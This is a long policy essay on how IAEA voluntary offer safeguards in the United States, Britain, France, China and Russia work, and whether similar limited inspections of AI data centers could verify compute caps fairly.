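# Voluntary IAEA inspections in nuclear-weapon states as a model for inspecting AI data centers in the United States and China

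## Nuclear inspections, compute caps and the charge of a double standard

Under a voluntary offer agreement, a state that may lawfully keep nuclear weapons lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into some of its nuclear facilities, although no treaty requires it to. The IAEA checks what states do with their nuclear material. The five states with such agreements are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

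As Wasil noted in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), people who want international limits on artificial intelligence, including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, have for some years looked to the IAEA as a template. The United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models, would have the most to inspect under any such limit and are also the states best placed to refuse. The nuclear powers were in much the same position in the 1960s, and offering to accept inspections voluntarily was part of their response.

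### The treaty bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and they may keep their arsenals. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which give up the right to acquire such weapons and accept IAEA safeguards (accounting checks, measurements, cameras, seals and inspections). In exchange, the treaty offers help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by all parties, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament. Liou, in *Legally bound*, an IAEA guide to safeguards agreements, counted 191 parties in 2022, of which 186 were non-nuclear-weapon states.

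The treaty requires those 186 states to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Each state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA must verify that none of it goes into weapons. As Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the state reports how much material it holds and where, and inspectors visit the declared facilities, measure the material against the state's records, check the plant's layout and keep it under surveillance. Inspections used to be weak at detecting anything a state had not declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and, in most states, access to more places.

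Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state that has no obligation to accept inspections lists the facilities it is willing to open. These are called eligible facilities, and the state can leave off any it wants to keep private. The IAEA then chooses which eligible facilities to inspect, if any, and those it chooses are called selected facilities. Many summaries wrongly say that the state picks the inspected sites. If it did, it could send every inspector to a single showpiece facility. Instead, it has to be prepared for inspectors at any facility it lists.

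The purpose of inspections differs too. Safeguards in Japan or Brazil back up a promise not to build nuclear weapons. A nuclear-weapon state has made no such promise, so it can run a warhead plant near an inspected reactor without breaking any rule. Liou gives some practical reasons for inspecting anyway: the United Kingdom holds large amounts of plutonium under safeguards, and when a nuclear-weapon state ships material to a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors save effort by verifying and sealing it before it leaves. The older reason is political: the United States and Britain first made their offers in 1967, during the treaty negotiations, to show that they would accept the inspections they were asking of others.

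### Capping compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it either as work, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), or as equipment, in specialised chips. A compute cap can limit either one, and the choice greatly affects inspectors' work.

A cap on a training run limits the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a clear example: a ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, compulsory approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and no restriction on anything smaller. For a sense of scale, take a chip that can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and suppose that training keeps it 40 per cent busy, both round figures for a good data-center chip of about 2023. A thousand of these would reach the ban in

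$$\frac{10^{24}}{1000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 29 days. Ten thousand would get there in three days. One chip on its own would take 79 years.

A cap on chips held limits how many chips a state or company may run together, whatever it uses them for. Because training is slower with fewer chips, this has some of the same effect as a cap on training runs. However, an owner with only a thousand chips could still pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in a month, while an owner with a million could comply with a cap on training runs by using the chips to serve customers, yet be able to break it within an hour.

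Inspectors can count chips much as IAEA inspectors count fuel rods, and Wasil describes proposals to track advanced chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium. A training run is harder to identify, because the chips that trained a model last week may be running models for customers this week. Monitoring under the draft treaty therefore begins by determining whether the chips in a building are training new models or running existing ones.

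Some proposals would require more intrusive inspections. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. An auditor would have to sort the company's workloads by purpose, which requires much more trust than counting hardware.

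### Why the checking has to happen at data centers

A finished model fits on a few disks, and examining it shows little about how much compute was used to train it. The chips are much harder to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of them working together, and they need a large building with a lot of power and cooling. That building is the obvious place for one government to check whether another is keeping to a compute cap.

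*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, treats physical inspection as the most straightforward method and the one with the strongest precedent, usually the IAEA. It rates inspection as deployable now. However, the survey also draws on work by Brundage and colleagues, who graded AI audits by the assurance they give. Their top grade combines short-notice visits with hardware tests, destruction of sample chips and continuous monitoring against active deception, and they judged it not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore enter data centers now but might struggle to catch a capable government that is trying to deceive them. Inspections also take a lot of labour and leave sites unobserved between visits.

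*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. The same argument applies to states, since a state that draws up its own list of sites for inspection could leave out the ones where it does such work.

Baker is more hopeful about the rest. Data center owners will worry about exposing their secrets, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. This hope depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing the data and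 software on them.

### Where caps stand in late 2026

No binding international cap on compute was in force in early December 2026, and the best-known proposals of that autumn mostly limit something else. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. It places the difficulty of verifying compliance in the last step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause and outlines legislation in five areas: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and pacing the frontier. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how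 capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would cap capability, and the suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal names no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. The British government hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) include independent checks on developers but no limit on compute. The accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies reached in September is voluntary, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

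### The discrimination objection

The discrimination objection is that a regime is illegitimate because it binds or inspects some states and spares the powerful ones. In the nuclear case, it combines two grievances. The first is that five states may have nuclear weapons and the rest may not. India, which never joined the treaty, has objected to this for decades. The second is about inspection. A German or Japanese reactor operator has to host inspectors and deal with the cost, the interruptions and the worry about commercial secrets, while an American competitor would not have to without a voluntary offer. Opening some American reactors to inspection can ease the second grievance but not the first.

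Enforcement makes both grievances worse. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but it can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five states hold permanent seats and vetoes. Wasil gives an example from chemical weapons, which have their own inspectorate. That body suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support.

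Whether an AI treaty creates a double standard depends a good deal on how its cap is worded. A ban on all new training above $10^{24}$ FLOP would treat every country equally on paper, but American and Chinese companies already have models trained with far more compute than that. If they may keep running those models, the cap stops a latecomer in Brazil or Nigeria from catching up. The nuclear treaty's cut-off date had a similar effect. If the leading AI countries instead exempted themselves from the cap, or accepted it but refused inspections, the complaint would be almost identical to the one made about the nuclear treaty.

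Baker describes a more generous arrangement, in which a few leading countries bind themselves and require an independent safety auditor to approve any high-risk training run on their territory. But Baker adds that the states outside the agreement would have to be sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred "or otherwise blocked" from dangerous development, and a state blocked by an agreement it never joined would have an obvious grievance. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China already work somewhat like this, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks China's cooperation on safety.

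A voluntary offer by the United States and China might answer the objection. Presumably, each would list data centers it was willing to open and an international inspectorate would choose among them, as in the nuclear case. But a nuclear-weapon state has no limit on its own weapons that inspectors at a listed reactor could catch it breaking. An AI leader that had accepted a compute cap would have such a limit, so inspections would need to detect cheating as well as demonstrate good faith. An arrangement that is adequate for demonstrating good faith may be poor at detecting cheating.

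The best reason to take the idea seriously anyway is that inspection regimes tend to start small. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International safeguards covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a state, and the superpowers tried inspections of intermediate-range missiles before allowing them for long-range ones. For AI, Baker advises building an incomplete system early, with powers that let states close the gaps quickly once they are willing.

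That will was hard to find in 2026. In November Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Two months earlier Trump had rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unachievable. That same weekend, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI. The governments of those economies have the most reason to call a cap unfair, and a worldwide cap would need their consent.

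## What the American, British and French agreements allow inspectors to do

The United States turned its offer into a treaty with the IAEA, which it signed in November 1977 and brought into force in December 1980. Specialists usually call the treaty INFCIRC/288, after its IAEA document number. *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a web page by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, gives the full text and a history of the negotiations. The agreement is voluntary only in that the United States chose to sign it, and it has been binding since 1980. While the United States stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it can withdraw from the agreement only by giving six months' notice, after the two sides have tried and failed to agree on changes.

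### How an American facility comes under inspection

Under Article 1(b), the United States gives the IAEA a list of its facilities, leaving out those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". Article 1(a) covers the nuclear material in every other facility, whoever owns it. But the agreement does not define national security significance, and the United States alone decides which facilities have it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors and fuel plants, says in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the government reviews facilities before listing them and has listed more than 250 licensed ones since the agreement took effect.

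Under Article 2(b), the IAEA tells the United States from time to time which facilities on the current list it wants to safeguard. The United States cannot veto these choices, but it can get much the same result by removing a facility from the list.

Article 2(c) limits the IAEA's choice of facilities in one respect, by requiring it to take account of the American government's duty to treat similar firms alike. A fuel maker that was inspected could fairly complain if its closest rival never was. The IAEA therefore rotated its selections. Between 1981 and 1988 it picked a different commercial fuel plant and two power reactors about every two years and released the previous ones. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for a lighter reporting duty. In 1976 its director general told the Board of Governors, the member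 states that oversee the agency, that it would look for advanced designs and for facilities that were sensitive in international competition, since the offer's purpose was to reassure commercial rivals abroad.

Once inside, inspectors must follow the procedures they use at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states (Article 3(c)). Easier inspections would not have resolved foreign competitors' complaint.

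### What the United States keeps

The United States can change the list at any time without the IAEA's agreement. To remove a selected facility under Article 34, it gives the IAEA advance notice of the removal date and of the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it may skip the advance notice. Safeguards end at the time the United States specifies. For an eligible facility that the IAEA has not selected, the United States has to provide only the facility's name and the date.

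The United States can also remove nuclear material from a facility that stays on the list. If the material is going to a place that isn't on the list, the government notifies the IAEA first, and safeguards on the material stop when it leaves the facility (Article 12). The material can go to a weapons plant, because the agreement doesn't limit how the United States uses its nuclear material.

Even with these withdrawals, some material must remain under inspection, though the amount can be small. The agreement suspended safeguards that the United States had accepted under other agreements, and Article 22 requires the material under inspection to at least match, in amount and composition, what those agreements would have covered. In August 1981 the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor with plutonium in storage, which satisfied an existing obligation to safeguard two kilograms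 of plutonium.

The IAEA also needs American approval for each individual inspector, and the United States can require it to study especially sensitive design documents on American premises instead of receiving copies. If the United States repeatedly refuses inspectors and this hinders inspections, the IAEA's Board can take up the matter. Britain and France have the same rights under their agreements.

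### What the IAEA can conclude

To compare material with the records, the IAEA and the state divide a plant into material balance areas, zones in which they can measure everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator counts the stock, and the inspectors check the count. The figure that matters is the material unaccounted for, the difference between what the books predict and what the count finds:

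$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose an area opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. According to the books, it should then hold 520 kg. If the count comes to 517 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA's formal finding for each area is the unaccounted-for amount and its limits of accuracy.

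In Japan or Brazil, a gap in the nuclear material accounts too large to explain raises the suspicion of a weapons programme. In the United States, the same gap would suggest only that someone had moved material without telling the IAEA, when the government could have withdrawn it lawfully by sending a notice. Article 28 of the US agreement therefore directs inspectors to detect withdrawals "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". The IAEA can conclude at most that the material under safeguards stayed in peaceful use or that the United States withdrew it as the agreement allows.

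The IAEA can draw that conclusion only for the facilities it has selected, not for other facilities on the eligible list or for those left off it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) reflects this limit by putting states with voluntary offer agreements and Additional Protocols under a separate heading from states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

If the United States broke the agreement, for instance by secretly moving safeguarded material, the IAEA Board could call on it to remedy the breach. If it failed to do so, the Board could report the breach to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

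### Reporting without routine inspection

During the negotiations, Australia and several other non-nuclear-weapon states argued that every eligible American facility should carry some of the burden, even if inspectors never came. One proposal was for all unselected facilities to submit design information and accounts. The IAEA feared that this would overwhelm its staff, so the negotiators added a protocol to the agreement that gave the agency a second power to select facilities.

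A facility that the IAEA picks under this protocol must describe its design, keep accounting records for five years and report changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of each month. Inspectors may visit to check the design information, with at least a week's notice, but they make no routine inspections. The IAEA can compare one facility's reports with another's, for example by matching a fuel plant's shipments against a reactor's receipts, but it does not regularly check the reports against the material itself.

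The arrangement also keeps facilities ready for full inspection. When the IAEA moves a facility up to full inspection, or back down from it, the design information and agreed procedures carry over. In December 2020, four NRC-licensed facilities were in this tier.

### One facility from listing to removal

The Department of Energy's Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio went through the whole procedure in two years. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the useful isotope in uranium. The United States added the plant to the list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it in August.

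Once the plant was selected, the government had to send an initial report by 30 September on all the nuclear material there at the end of August. It also had to supply design information: the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route that material took through it and how the operator kept accounts. Inspectors may visit a plant to check this information. The government and the IAEA then aim to agree within 90 days on a facility attachment, which sets out how safeguards will work at that site. The owner of a private plant may join these talks. DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, guidance from a Defense Department programme, calls close cooperation by the facility's manager especially important. The programme's main security concern is that inspectors might learn classified or proprietary information.

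Until the attachment exists, inspectors can make ad hoc inspections wherever the initial report shows safeguarded material. After that, they may go only to agreed "strategic points" on routine inspections, where they can take measurements and watch the operator take samples. They may also examine the records and use cameras and seals. They give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, but they may make some routine inspections unannounced.

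IAEA inspectors at Portsmouth had occasional unannounced access to the cascade halls, the rooms that held the centrifuges. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material if the operator runs or connects the machines differently, and a week's warning might give the operator enough time to undo the changes.

The agreement limits the amount of routine inspection too. The unit is the person-day, one inspector at a facility for one day, and the yearly ceiling depends on the type of plant:

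- 50 person-days for a reactor or a sealed store;
- $30\sqrt{E}$ person-days, or 450 if that is more, for a plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent;
- $100 + 0.4E$ person-days for any other plant.

Here $E$ is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 tonnes enriched to 4 per cent comes to $100{,}000 \times 0.04^2 = 160$ effective kilograms. A plant with that much could receive up to 164 person-days of routine inspection a year. A plant with five effective kilograms or less gets one routine inspection.

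The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985. The material left in July, inspections stopped, and the United States took the plant off the list. This was an ordinary closure, but the government could have ended the inspections with the same sort of notice while the machines were still running.

### Britain before and after Brexit

Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude a voluntary offer agreement, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). The agreement took effect in August 1978, more than two years before the American one. Its parties were Britain, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose own inspectors check civil nuclear material in its member states. When Britain left Euratom, it needed a new agreement. In March 2018 the government promised that this would have the same principles and scope as the old one, according to Dalton's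 *Brexit* (2018). The new agreement replaced the old one without a gap on 31 December 2020.

Britain's original agreement and the one now in force both accept safeguards on all civil material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) quotes these words from the original, and they also appear in the current text, the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021). Britain draws up a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects from it.

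The British commitment is somewhat tighter than the American one. The United States may remove facilities from its list "as it deems appropriate", whereas Britain may remove them only for national security reasons and must always give advance notice. Removing a facility to spare a company inconvenience would therefore break the British agreement. However, the IAEA has no procedure for testing the reason Britain gives. It could take a dispute to arbitration, but it would have very little evidence for an argument about British national security. Britain can also list part of a facility, which would be useful where civil and military work share a site.

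The American and British agreements differ more in how they treat eligible facilities that the IAEA has not selected. In the United States, these facilities have no obligations to the IAEA unless it picks them for the reporting tier. In Britain, every listed facility has to report, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* confirms that the regulator sends the IAEA accounts and basic design information for all of them. Inspectors can also enter an unselected British facility to check its initial report or to verify material that is about to leave the country. In the United States, they have rights of this kind only at selected facilities.

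Euratom had a considerable role in the old arrangement. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) describes joint teams of Euratom and IAEA inspectors for the most sensitive plants, including those that enriched uranium or separated plutonium from used fuel. The teams would share working papers and, where possible, seals, and neither side's inspectors would be in charge. A Euratom inspector would normally pass requests to the operator. Both organisations would get identical copies of the data and draw their own conclusions.

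The Commission also estimated how much inspection this would take. For a plant that separated 1,000 kg of plutonium a year from fast-reactor fuel, it expected 670 person-days from Euratom and 630 from the IAEA. The ceiling for such a plant is $30\sqrt{1000}$, or about 949 person-days. For a British-type graphite power station, it expected 50 from Euratom and 48 from the IAEA, against a ceiling of 50. These were planning figures for facilities that the IAEA might select, but they suggest that a selected British plant would have been inspected almost as fully as one under compulsory safeguards. The Commission stated that safeguards in Britain would be similar to those in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states under similar conditions.

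Since Brexit, the IAEA has checked the findings of a British nuclear accounting system instead of the one run by Euratom, the European inspectorate. The IAEA's rights are much the same, but Britain no longer has a second international body inspecting its facilities.

### France's narrower offer

France signed its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in July 1978, and the agreement took effect in September 1981. France was then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so unlike the United States and Britain, it had no treaty to promote. According to the preamble of the IAEA's *Accord entre la France, la Communauté Européenne de l'Energie Atomique* (1981), the agreement was meant to encourage more states to accept safeguards.

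The American and British agreements cover all civil nuclear facilities except those that involve national security. The French agreement covers only material that France has designated, in facilities that France has put on a list. France may remove a facility from the list at any time without giving a reason, provided that it tells Euratom and the IAEA beforehand. The agreement has no national security exclusion because France can already keep any facility off the list for any reason, even a purely civil reactor.

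France insisted that its safeguards agreement have no direct or indirect effect on any material except what France explicitly decided to submit, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision giving guidelines to the Commission for the negotiation* (1977). France must also consent to the detailed arrangements for applying safeguards.

For facilities on the list, the French agreement works like the British one. The IAEA selects which facilities to inspect routinely, and the others still have to supply information. But Euratom has a larger role under the French agreement. It collects the operators' reports and passes them to the IAEA, which verifies Euratom's findings. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and observe Euratom's inspectors where that is enough to meet the IAEA's objectives. They also take independent measurements, but they can go beyond observation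 only where the detailed arrangements provide for it or where something unforeseen makes it essential and urgent.

Euratom checks civil material in France under its own treaty, even at civil plants that are not on the list. A Brazilian or Indian critic might not find that very reassuring, because Euratom is a European body and France is a member.

### China and Russia

According to the ONR, the five voluntary offer agreements cover "some or all" of each state's peaceful nuclear activities. The Soviet Union's agreement took effect in 1985 and passed to Russia, and China's took effect in 1989. Both resemble the French agreement, which covers only what the state designates. If China modeled an offer of data centers on its own agreement, it would name them one at a time and make no general promise to list those outside military use.

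### The Additional Protocols and the American exclusion

An Additional Protocol covers places beyond the listed facilities, such as uranium mines, centrifuge factories, and laboratories that study the fuel cycle without handling nuclear material. It also provides for complementary access, which means visits to places that routine inspections don't cover. All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols, even though the undeclared nuclear work that a protocol helps uncover is legal for them. Their protocols mostly give the IAEA information that helps it detect secret programmes in other countries.

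Under the version of the British protocol published by the UK government (2024), Britain declares government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle only if the work is for a non-nuclear-weapon state, in cooperation with one or otherwise relevant to one, so a purely British project can go undeclared. France signed its protocol, also with Euratom as a party, in September 1998, on the same day that Britain signed its first. China's protocol, in force since 2002, and Russia's, in force since 2007, concentrate on dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, like Britain's. Most complementary access visits are to places that a state has declared, so a shorter declaration leaves inspectors fewer places they can ask to visit.

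The United States went further, at least on paper, by accepting the whole model protocol that the IAEA wrote for non-nuclear-weapon states, though it added a national security exclusion. It signed in 1998, and the protocol took effect in 2009. Inspectors may ask to visit any part of a declared nuclear site, a declared mine or a decommissioned facility. They may also ask to take environmental samples, such as dust that could carry traces of nuclear work, at any location they name. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

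The exclusion allows the United States to leave a location out of its declaration, refuse a visit or forbid a particular technique if inspectors would otherwise gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to information about them. The United States alone decides when this condition is met. When the government sent the protocol to the Senate in 2002, it said it would bar sampling at current and former weapons production sites.

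Instead of refusing access, the state can use managed access, which means letting inspectors in while hiding what they should not see. Staff might clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room. Any state with an Additional Protocol may use managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, but only nuclear-weapon states may use it to protect military secrets.

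The United States has also told the IAEA that it expects the visits to be used to improve safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states and to learn how to detect hidden activities there. The IAEA accepts that the United States will continue to have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at sites in its civil programme.

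## The case that a limited offer shares the burden fairly

The first voluntary offers responded to a narrow, commercial complaint. In 1967 the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany and Italy, objected that inspectors would cost their nuclear companies money and might take trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face no inspections. The main argument for a limited offer is that a government can partly answer this complaint by letting inspectors into a few of its own plants.

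### What the allies feared

The most detailed account of the quarrel is a formerly secret history by Robert Lambert, part of the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*. It draws mostly on American cables, so it gives the allies' views as American diplomats heard them.

The West Germans worried most about spying. The American ambassador in Bonn predicted that they would object to East European inspectors, and in March 1967 the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, warned of industrial espionage. One of Brandt's diplomats suggested that inspectors should follow only the flow of nuclear material through a plant. The science minister asked whether inspection could be fully automated. Canada accepted the treaty's aims but feared a commercial disadvantage if its competitors escaped inspection.

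A later volume of the U.S. Department of State's history covers the Italian and Japanese objections. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian official, said that Italy's constitution ruled out treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also expected France, which was staying out of the treaty, to attract nuclear investment away from its neighbours. Japanese officials told a visiting American team that it would be "completely unbearable" if the treaty obstructed their research.

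American officials thought the allies were exaggerating. William Foster, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), pointed out that a host country could have a say in the nationalities of its inspectors. He also told the Germans that inspecting the Yankee power reactor in the United States took two men two days. Vice President Humphrey added that most of the supposed secrets were already in published literature. These points were reasonable, but they came from a country whose own industry would have no duty to accept inspectors.

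### The offers of December 1967

On 21 February 1967, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed that the United States volunteer its peaceful nuclear activities for inspection, to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards easier for other countries to accept. A month later, the United States asked Britain to join the offer. The treaty could not require inspections in every nuclear power because the Soviet Union refused to accept inspectors, and the United States did not want to lose the treaty over the issue.

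In April ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, told the Germans that the United States would open its plants only if other countries accepted the safeguards that the treaty required of them. President Johnson kept this condition in the public offer on 2 December. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself, and that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, made a similar offer on 4 December.

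The first reactions were warm. Italy's president, Giuseppe Saragat, immediately welcomed Johnson's announcement, and Brandt called it an important move towards equal and mutual controls. The Japanese also welcomed the offer but were "not entirely satisfied", according to the U.S. Department of State. They also wanted a general review of IAEA safeguards when the treaty took effect. This was a sensible request, since sharing the existing inspections would not improve them.

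### Why a sample seemed enough

The treaty came into force in March 1970, and nearly 50 governments then met in Vienna to work out what the inspections would involve and who would pay for them. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains that the United States and Britain had about as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting every facility covered by the two countries' offers would have doubled the safeguards budget. In March 1967, the United States had told Britain that the offers would not unduly overload the IAEA, although the agency then had only 12 inspectors.

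The extra money would have added very little security, since the United States and Britain could lawfully make nuclear weapons anyway. Member states fund the IAEA, so West Germany and Japan would also have helped pay for inspecting their competitors.

Australia proposed a compromise in which the IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and could inspect the rest less thoroughly. West Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed it. This is probably the best evidence that a limited offer can be fair, because the countries that had complained agreed that inspecting a sample would resolve their complaint. They also had a financial reason to agree, but they could have insisted on equal treatment at the nuclear powers' expense.

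The preamble to the American agreement with the IAEA follows the same reasoning. It says that the offer is meant to show non-nuclear-weapon states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and that the IAEA should spend no more than this purpose requires.

As a way of dividing work equally, the offer was hopeless. In early 1981 the IAEA chose three American facilities for full inspection from a list of more than 200. If the cost of inspection were the same at every plant, the average eligible American plant would have carried about

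$$\frac{3}{200} = 1.5 \text{ per cent}$$

of the burden on a comparable plant in Japan, where inspection was compulsory.

The case for the offer depends on a different idea of fairness. The allies had predicted that inspectors would damage a company's business, and inspecting a few companies can test that. Australia's criteria made the test hard, because a plant with a new design that competes for foreign orders has more secrets to lose than an ordinary power station. If such a plant can host inspectors without losing customers, the owner of an older reactor in Japan has less to fear. The allies would have learned less from a random sample of the same size, since it would have consisted mostly of routine plants.

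The offer also gave American companies a reason to care how inspectors behaved. An American fuel maker that disliked a clumsy procedure would complain to the US government, which had far more influence over the IAEA than a Japanese utility did. Any improvement would also benefit the Japanese utility, because the same procedures applied in both countries. This works even if the IAEA inspects only a small sample, as long as companies do not know which of them it will choose next.

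But the argument has two gaps. A sample is better evidence about cost and disruption than about secrets, because a company can measure the hours its staff spend with inspectors but may never find out that a competitor obtained a design through an inspector. The American plan of March 1967 also left out uranium enrichment plants, because Washington did not want the technology to spread. That month, Italian scientists were asking whether European countries could build an enrichment plant together, and Washington replied that they could if they accepted safeguards. Inspectors would therefore have visited a European enrichment plant but not the American ones, even though enrichment was one of the industry's most sensitive technologies.

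The argument also depends on inspections being a light burden. Four person-days a year at a reactor is little enough that few owners would care much if a competitor escaped it. However, the European Commission estimated 1,300 for a plutonium separation plant. Showing the owner of such a plant that an American reactor had coped with inspectors would not have reduced the plant's own burden.

### Whether the offers brought the allies in

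The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the two offers "instrumental" in getting the main industrial countries to accept the treaty, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. But the bureau is part of the government that made the larger offer, allies tend to be polite about concessions, and the confidential record is more mixed.

The offer succeeded most clearly with Canada. In February 1967 Canadian diplomats indicated they might be satisfied if the United States and Britain accepted safeguards when the treaty opened for signature. In September Canada said it was ready to reconsider its objection to discrimination if both countries made the promise publicly. It also reasoned that the Soviet Union would never accept inspection, so there was no point in holding out for it. Still, Canada named the offer as its condition before Johnson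 announced it, which is better evidence of the offer's influence than praise given afterwards.

West Germany was much harder to persuade. The German ambassador to NATO had already said in September that the Anglo-American offer made the American draft less discriminatory, so Bonn knew about the idea well before Johnson's speech. On 5 December Fisher reported that the official German and Italian reactions had been very favourable and hoped they would help break the deadlock over the treaty's safeguards article. But at a NATO meeting the next day, the Germans were still asking for reciprocal and non-discriminatory safeguards, and the Italians had reservations about all three drafts.

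Both countries had other worries that inspections of American reactors could not settle. They did not want the IAEA to replace Euratom, and they feared that France would gain an advantage by staying out. The Italians and many Germans wanted to keep open the possibility of a united Europe with its own nuclear weapons. In April 1967, American intelligence officials suspected that Bonn was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame, though they had no direct evidence. If they were right, the complaint about business was partly an excuse, and no offer would have been enough.

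The German requests in early 1968 were mostly about security: a nuclear guarantee for Europe, the length of the treaty, Soviet interpretations of its text and the status of East Germany. Concern about commercial unfairness had become less prominent. The offer may explain this change, but negotiators had also revised the safeguards article in the meantime.

Kurt Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, never approved the treaty, according to the National Security Archive. West Germany signed it in November 1969, soon after Brandt replaced Kiesinger as chancellor. Nearly two years had passed since Johnson's speech, and the offer had not changed in that time.

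Countries also had good reasons to join that were unrelated to the offers. In a letter published by the Wilson Center, Brandt warned Kiesinger that West Germany was "remaining alone" and that nobody would show solidarity with it or defend it. Countries were also concerned about fuel, because the draft treaty barred its members from supplying nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. Belgium asked Washington to assure it that its supplies would continue if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree. Humphrey told Brandt that the United States would help West Germany obtain fuel once the safeguards question was settled.

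India is a useful comparison because its main objections were not commercial. In February 1968 the US government told India that the two offers should meet concerns about commercial discrimination. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy programme, replied that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep building up their arsenals and left India without support against China. In April an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty.

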